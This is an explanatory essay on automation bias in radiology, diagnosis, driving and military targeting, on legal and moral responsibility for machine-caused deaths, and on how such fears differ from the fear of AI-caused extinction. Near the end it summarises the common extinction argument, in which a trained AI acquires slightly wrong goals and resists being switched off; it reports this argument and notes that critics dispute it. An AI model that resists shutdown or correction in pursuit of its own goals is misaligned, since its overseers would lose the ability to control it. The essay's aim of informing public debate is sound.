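Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI program. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

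| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping. Nobody read the scans without suggestions, so the two effects can't be separated. The invented program was also wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, far more often than real products are, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

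A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the marks. Experience seems to help, although each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

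A program can also mislead a doctor by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors, so the drop doesn't show how many cancers hospitals miss this way. But the results suggest that readers search less carefully where the program has marked nothing.

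Seeing someone else's answer first may make it harder for people to reach their own, and this problem is not unique to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same wrong advice from either an "AI" or a "human expert", and it reduced their accuracy about equally. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second radiologist would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a human.

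### Doctors and language models

Doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions.

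Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three untouched cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. That is a large effect for advice that doctors could ignore. About 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service. But every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

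Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of doctors who had not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the doctors were probably not copying the assessments. But the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, so it doesn't show that they would have noticed a mistake.

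### Identifying aircraft

In the largest experiment on military decisions, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they could change their answer after seeing a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random.

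People moderately familiar with AI deferred to it most, changing their answer after its advice 29% of the time, compared with 19% among the least familiar and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. Changing an answer is right when the advice is correct, so these figures measure deference rather than error.

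Participants also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which fits the idea that pressure increases deference. But those rounds both gave participants less time and made the aircraft harder to see, so the experiment can't separate the effects of hurry and lack of information.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong and participants could see enough to know it, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

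Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still being tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). The young civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but so might West Point's selection of its students, or the fact that the cadets took part three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. Neither group had to identify a real aircraft with lives at stake.

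Crews have relied too much on automation in war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in the automated system and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings.

### Overruling a correct machine

People can also cause deaths by rejecting a machine's correct judgment. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

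Kahn and colleagues report that people in their experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably much too high. The experiment had 702 civilians with five easier rounds each, and four of its nine conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis covers 1,592, close to that total, so it seems to count even rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

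Medicine provides better evidence of wasted advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who could consult it. Those doctors would have scored about 16 points higher by handing in the model's answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. It also used only six written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later trial that did find a modest improvement when doctors used GPT-4 for patient care tasks.

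Sánchez offers a plausible but untested reason why AI helped the radiologists in MASAI and not these doctors. A mark on a mammogram directs a radiologist to a spot that takes seconds to inspect, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. A doctor who can't do that much work for every suggestion has to guess, and may accept a wrong suggestion or reject a correct one.

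### When a reviewer adds errors

Human review can increase the number of errors. Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and a human reviewer catches a third of its errors but also overrules 1% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 200 errors, of which the reviewer catches 67 and misses 133. The reviewer also turns 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs into errors, which brings the total to 231, up from 200 without review.

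The reviewer overrules only 1% of the machine's correct outputs, but this adds many errors because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 49% of the machine's errors or overrule fewer than 0.7% of its correct outputs.

The same reviewer becomes less useful as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Errors per 10,000 cases, machine alone | Errors per 10,000 cases, with the reviewer |
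|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 757 |
| 2% | 200 | 231 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 133 |

Counting all errors equally can be misleading, however. If the 67 errors the reviewer catches are missed cancers and the 98 new ones are unnecessary follow-up tests, most patients would probably welcome the review. In war, a reviewer who stops 67 strikes on civilians saves lives immediately, even if wrongly rejecting 98 lawful targets may prolong the battle. This is a strong argument for letting a person veto strikes, but a much weaker one for letting that person add targets the machine rejected, since those errors could kill civilians too.

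The example also assumes that the reviewer's catch rate stays the same as the machine improves, but it may well fall. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct outputs in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and so has little reason to check it closely.

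### Watching a car drive itself

Drivers of Level 2 cars have to stay alert for hours at a time, watching for a mistake that may not come for weeks. If a car needed help once every 1,000 miles, someone who drove 30 miles a day would go about a month between mistakes.

Attention slips as drivers get used to the system. In 2020 IIHS, the insurers' research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on a small group of volunteers who used such cars for a month. By the end, drivers whose system kept the car in its lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

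Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to intervene. Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in 2018 in which people supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits. They apparently expected the car to deal with it.

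Drivers of Level 3 cars may be slow to take over when the car signals them to. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in a 2017 simulator study that drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 70 mph, a car travels about half a mile in 26 seconds. The average takeover time is a poor basis for designing the warning, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash.

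In 2018 a self-driving Volvo being tested in Tempe killed a pedestrian, despite having an operator behind the wheel to intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. A more attentive operator might have saved the pedestrian, but a safety system shouldn't depend on people staying alert through long stretches when nothing happens. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Waymo's much better record comes from cars that don't rely on a driver to catch their mistakes.

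### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer must also be able to do the task without help, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. Researchers have studied this most directly in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

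The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may explain the fall in detection. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. The later group had more men, though, and men are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection. Doctors found about as many cancers as before, eight compared with six, but these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

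A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
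|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian study, AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher odds. Budzyń and colleagues estimated 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

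Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That would be good news for a doctor who moves to a hospital without it, but a reviewer has to catch the program's mistakes while still using it every day.

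### What makes a reviewer useful

A reviewer needs enough time to reach their own judgement. One Israeli officer reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which might be enough to spot a wrong name but not to weigh the evidence against a person.

Extra time is of little use to the person checking an AI's decision without independent information, such as a recent photograph of the school in Minab. Radiologists can be somewhat more independent if they record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, although this uses up some of the time the AI saves.

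Independent information can also come from other software. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Its advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the combined accuracy ratings of three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. But the three models may miss some of the same errors, and a doctor could come to trust a green light as uncritically as the original advice.

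Having the program explain its recommendations is less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

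Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. An officer who must explain every rejection but no approvals will learn to approve. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no individual officer is biased. Training officers would not fix this, because they would already be following the procedure.

Finally, reviewers need practice on known errors. Airport scanners already insert false images of weapons into x-rays of luggage to keep staff alert and test them. A hospital could do the same with false AI reports, provided that it removed them before they reached patients. It could also measure how many errors reviewers catch. Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors disagree with AI, but a doctor who never disagrees might be inattentive or might be using an excellent program, and the hospital could use the false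 reports to find out which.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. It has no agreed definition, but the basic idea is that a person must understand the situation well enough, and early enough, to change what happens, which signing off on a decision or sitting behind the wheel does not guarantee.

Keeping a human in charge of a Level 2 car would require a system that checks whether the driver is watching and stops the car safely if the driver doesn't respond. A Level 3 car would have to give enough warning for drivers who are slow to react, and stop safely if they don't take over. Without these safeguards, the driver is mainly there to take the blame. Nobody in a robotaxi can correct its mistakes at the last second, so human control comes from the company and regulators, who can limit where it drives, test its updates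 and take the fleet off the road.

To be in charge in medicine, a doctor would need to see the scan and the patient's history as well as the AI's conclusion, and have time to disagree. Where software clears x-rays alone, people control only the program, not the decision about each patient. A hospital that has measured how well both its program and its reviewers perform may reasonably find that reviewing some of the program's results does more harm than good. It should then tell patients that no doctor looks at those images, because most would assume that one does.

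An officer reviewing a target recommendation would need recent evidence from a source other than the one behind the recommendation. The army would also have to strike no more targets than its reviewers could properly check. At 15 minutes per target, ten reviewers could check about 320 in an eight-hour day, and the rest would have to wait.

A draft text from the UN weapons talks in May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that urges training against this bias. Neither passage sets a minimum review time or requires anyone to test how many errors reviewers catch.

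When a weapon selects its own target, people have to do most of the controlling before launch, by limiting where and how long it searches and what it may attack. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles may leave its operator only seconds to cancel an attack. The more important decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic when airliners are flying nearby.

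## Who is held responsible when a machine's decision kills?

When a machine kills someone on the road, a company usually pays, but any criminal punishment tends to fall on the person who was supposed to be watching the machine. Patients can sue a doctor for overruling an AI or for trusting it. In war, bereaved families often can't find out who made the decision. Some philosophers think there is also a problem no court could fix, because in certain cases nobody deserves the blame.

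### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses the example of a candle to show that people are normally responsible for what they control. If someone burns down a house with a candle that works as expected, they are to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users learn how a product will behave from its instructions, which may be unwritten. This knowledge lets them control the product, so they are responsible for the results as long as it behaves as expected.

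A machine that learns may do something that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no pathologist to check the result. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it will sometimes tell healthy people that they have one. Because the designers have done their best, this leaves a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm but no person seems fairly to blame.

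Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Together, the two philosophers' arguments rest on four claims:

- People are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
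- The maker of a learning machine can't foresee what it will do.
- The user sets the machine going but doesn't choose the particular act.
- Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment has to make the offender suffer.

Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines and must find a new way to assign responsibility. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use them. He argues that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them "like vermin".

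### Risk, accidents and command

The claim about foresight is the weakest. Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning while they work, such as a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. Medical programs and robotaxis mostly run fixed software between updates, so a company can test the version people will use. From those tests it can estimate how many x-rays a program will misread, though it can't predict which ones.

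Matthias replies that a statistic doesn't rule out errors by a machine, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for them. But people are often to blame for taking a risk, and a drunk driver is to blame without knowing who will be hurt or whether anyone will.

A drunk driver who kills someone is to blame because the risk was unreasonable. A company may have done nothing wrong if it tested its machine well, was honest about the error rate and made the machine safer than a person. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would then call a death an accident. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a review of the debate, describes their comparison with a bridge that collapses in a once-in-a-century storm. If strengthening the bridge enough would have cost far too much, the engineers are not necessarily at fault.

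That seems right for cars and scans, provided that a regulator decides how much risk is acceptable and the public can check the results. Bereaved people may still want someone to punish. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where there is no suitable person to punish. This gap is a source of anger, but wanting to punish someone doesn't make anyone guilty. Families can reasonably demand an explanation and compensation even when nobody deserves prison.

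In war, the usual answer is that the commander is responsible. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be held responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

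Oimann points out two difficulties with applying this doctrine to weapons. The doctrine depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and a machine may be unable to commit one because it has no intentions. It is also hard to say what a commander should have known about software that other people designed and trained.

A simpler approach is to hold commanders responsible for the decision to use the weapon. Sparrow thinks this is unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because commanders would take the blame for choices they didn't make. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

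The comparison with child soldiers supports the opposing view, that officers can be held responsible. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them in combat, so a commander who does so is guilty whatever the children go on to do. An army could similarly hold officers responsible for releasing a weapon that they had good reason to think would hit civilians, because they controlled that choice. If the weapon had passed demanding tests and the officer had used it within its limits, an unexpected death might be an accident.

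Sparrow's hardest case also requires a machine with its own reasons for acting, perhaps even a wish for revenge. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery that the officer who used them was responsible. Today's weapons recognise objects far better, but there is no good evidence that any of them has motives. For now, his argument gives more reason to worry about future weapons than about those in use.

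### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019) worries in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the wrong person will take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew responded badly. American news reports mainly blamed the pilots, but French investigators also criticised the crew's training and the feedback from the plane's systems. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

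Elish explains that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage blaming the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before most of the public heard about the overdoses.

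The 2018 Uber death in Arizona fits Elish's description better, though not perfectly. Investigators found that the test car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and that Uber had disabled automatic braking that might have prevented the crash. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

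Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. The following year, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with the victim's family soon after the crash.

It was reasonable to blame the operator, because her job was to watch the road and she was looking at her phone. But Uber had designed a test that relied on one person staying alert for hours, and prosecuting only her left out the people responsible for that design.

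A civil jury can divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing a 22-year-old woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

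The jury put the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator and so overrode the car's speed control. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

A large company can pay punitive damages without any executive going to prison, so the damages don't fully satisfy people who want to see a person punished. But they give the company a reason to change its design or advertising, which probation for the driver would not do.

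### Whom do people blame for a crash?

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people treat human and machine drivers differently. Participants read about a fictional case in which a car shared by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. One of the two drove, and the other was supposed to step in if necessary. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each was to blame and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

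When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed whichever one it was. When both did, because one drove towards the pedestrian and the other failed to swerve, they blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Short story | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short story, repeated | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
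| Realistic news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Realistic news article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards carmakers, and that governments should therefore set safety standards. This is less convincing given the result from the representative sample, which is the best guide to an American jury and blamed the human only slightly more. The Miami jury gave the driver most of the blame, but it was not lenient towards Tesla.

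A machine driving alone scored 75.6 for blame when it hit the pedestrian, but only 59.5 when a human backup also failed to act. This is troubling because a company might deflect some blame by keeping a person behind the wheel, even if that person can't do the job well. The human in these stories could have swerved, so people had some reason to shift the blame, but they might also shift it when the human had little chance of preventing the crash.

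Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame an automated car more than a human for the same crash. Awad and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may blame humans more, but that research used dilemmas about which of two groups to hit. In a 2021 study of ordinary driving mistakes, Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated cars more, even in situations they considered harder for the car than for a human. The 2021 study is probably the better guide because most real crashes involve mistakes rather than dilemmas.

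### Doctors who disagree with AI

A radiologist who overrules an AI takes a legal risk. In a study published in 2025, 1,334 American adults acted as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 72.9% found against the radiologist when an AI had flagged the abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that only half found against the radiologist when the AI had also missed a brain bleed.

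That fell to a third when the jurors also learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Perhaps a low error rate made the bleed seem genuinely hard to see, or perhaps any figure reminded people that mistakes happen. Error rates also help a radiologist who has disagreed with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

When the radiologist consults the AI also affects how people assign blame. In an experiment described by Penn State, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, had failed in their duty. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the result. A first reading without the AI may therefore protect doctors in court as well as help them think independently.

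Mock jurors don't hear expert witnesses or argue with one another, so the percentages poorly predict how many real cases doctors would lose. Still, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes further research that found the same danger.

Doctors who worry about being blamed for overruling AI may defer to it even when they think it is wrong. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists decided not to call back most of the women whose scans the program had rated extra-high risk. If one of those women later developed cancer, her lawyer could point to the rating. Calling all of them back would be legally safer for the radiologists but would lead to many unnecessary tests.

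A British organisation that defends doctors against malpractice claims warned in June 2026 that doctors who follow an AI's advice could also be fully liable for its mistakes, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026). Its examples were a program that misses a lung tumour and one that wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin. It wants the government to treat AI as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers share the liability. The organisation has an interest in moving costs away from doctors, but it is right that a doctor can't inspect how a program was trained.

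Patients seem to favour sharing the blame between doctor and AI. In the Irish survey of radiology patients, 656 of 1,024 (64%) said that if the radiologist and the AI had both read a scan and the result was wrong, both would be at fault, according to AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*. A program can't pay damages or lose a licence, so in practice its share of the blame would have to fall on the company that made it or the hospital that bought it.

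The European Union has partly done this. Its new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a company can't escape liability just by saying that its program taught itself the mistake. This closes much of the gap that Matthias described, at least for compensation.

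### Britain's law on self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves much of the responsibility for driving from the person in the car to a company. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company has to take responsibility for it as its "authorised self-driving entity". If the car still needs a person who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They are still responsible for things like insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. For a car with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

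A regulator can fine the company, order it to fix a problem or withdraw its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury. That would cover the sort of concealment that followed the Cruise accident. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the car's insurer to compensate victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

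The handover could still create a moral crumple zone. When the car asks the user-in-charge to take over, they are protected only for a set period and then become responsible for the driving again. If that period is too short for drivers who are slow to take over, reasonable people will get the blame.

The Act wouldn't have protected the Tesla driver in Florida, because a Level 2 car doesn't count as self-driving and its driver remains responsible throughout. The Act does restrict marketing that could make people think such a car can drive itself, which addresses one reason drivers stop watching the road.

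The Act doesn't create a corporate equivalent of causing death by dangerous driving. If an authorised car kills someone because of an honest software mistake, the likely results are compensation, an investigation and perhaps a fine. Prosecutors could still charge a company with corporate manslaughter, but they would have to prove a gross failure in how it was run. This leaves a retribution gap, which is probably acceptable if the cars are much safer than human drivers. Sending an engineer to prison for an honest mistake would make other engineers less willing to report their own.

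### Deaths in war

The law can punish someone who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians or knowingly sends it to do so, but mistakes are much harder to prosecute. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) explains that failing to take precautions before an attack violates the laws of war but isn't a war crime in itself. Prosecutors must also prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, although a gross failure to check a target can be evidence of it.

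It is difficult to hold any one person responsible when many people each do a small part of the work. One person may leave a database out of date, another may set up the software without a check for old data, and a third may approve the target without knowing about either failure. Each may have been careless but not reckless enough to be convicted. Oimann distinguishes this "problem of many hands" from a true responsibility gap, because the organisation as a whole can still be responsible. Minab looks much more like a problem of many hands, since people could have prevented every known step that led to the strike.

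Responsibility is still hard to assign when a person approves each target. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a pilot who relies on an AI's description of a target may not be fully to blame if the description is wrong. Officers who approve targets from a ranked list are in a similar position. Blaming only the officer who approved the target would repeat the mistake Elish describes, particularly if commanders had demanded hundreds of approvals a day.

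AI can also make it harder to find out what happened. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the idea of a responsibility gap into two parts, one about knowledge and one about control. Most of the known cases in war involve missing knowledge. The US military could not tell whether it had used AI in the strike that killed the Iraqi student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The Asser Institute suggests better logs of how AI systems reach their recommendations. Logs would help investigators, but only if an army keeps them and lets someone outside the chain of command read them.

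Compensation is no easier to get. American law generally bars people from suing the government over combat in wartime or injuries abroad, and the military's condolence payments are voluntary. Courts often protect contractors that build equipment to a government-approved design. A family in Iran is therefore far less likely to win damages for a missile strike than a family in Florida is for a car crash.

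The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons without requiring proof of a crime. Victims' families would get money and a public finding of responsibility, and armies would have a reason to test their weapons properly. Payments would not replace criminal trials for reckless commanders. States would have to agree to the scheme, and the ones most likely to use autonomous weapons have the most to lose from it.

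## How does this fear differ from the fear of human extinction?

A patient who refuses to let AI read a scan usually fears that it will make mistakes, while someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity usually fears that it will be extremely good at something nobody wanted it to do. A person can have both fears, but crash rates and missed tumours are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, and most remedies for one fear do little about the other. The two fears are most alike in nuclear command, where one ordinary mistake about a sensor reading could kill billions of people.

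### The two fears side by side

| | AI making life-and-death decisions | AI causing human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from one failure | Usually one or a few, but about 156 at the school in Minab | All or nearly all people |
| Recovery | Survivors can fix the software and seek compensation | None after extinction, and perhaps none after a permanent loss of control |
| Past failures | Countable on the roads, partly countable in medicine, hardly countable in war | None to count |
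| Victims | A patient, a road user, people near a target | Everyone |
| What goes wrong | The machine errs at a job somebody gave it | In the usual account, the machine pursues aims of its own |
| Main remedies | Accuracy tests, crash reports, recalls, independent checks, lawsuits | Tests for dangerous behaviour before release, limits on the most powerful systems, international agreements |

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction starts with a company training an AI to pursue goals. Training is imprecise, so the AI ends up with goals slightly different from the intended ones. It then becomes better than people at planning, research and persuasion. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and much harder if the AI is switched off. The AI therefore resists anyone who might stop it, even if it doesn't hate them. Critics dispute every step, particularly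 the idea that software would have lasting goals of its own.

Some people instead fear that humans will use AI to cause extinction. A government or terrorist group could use it to design a lethal virus, for example, and the AI would be doing exactly what its users asked. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Most Americans do worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, but for many of them it isn't the main worry.

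The difference in what can be counted affects the evidence most. People who doubt that robotaxis are safer than human drivers can argue about the crash figures, but there is no such record for extinction. That AI hasn't killed everyone so far is very weak evidence of safety, because the systems people worry about are more powerful than any yet built, and nobody would be left to record the failure. Estimates of extinction risk therefore have to rest on arguments like the one above.

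Even a tiny chance of extinction could matter a great deal. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance each year amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths a year. But nobody knows the actual probability. If it were one in a thousand, the average would be eight million, and if it were zero, there would be nothing to worry about. This calculation is a good reason to study the subject, but it isn't enough to determine how worried to be.

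Most remedies for wrong diagnoses and crashes, such as recalls and lawsuits, depend on people learning from failure, so they don't help with extinction, which would leave nobody to learn. Independent testing before release could help with both problems, although the tests would differ. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development.

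### Dread, unfamiliarity and choice

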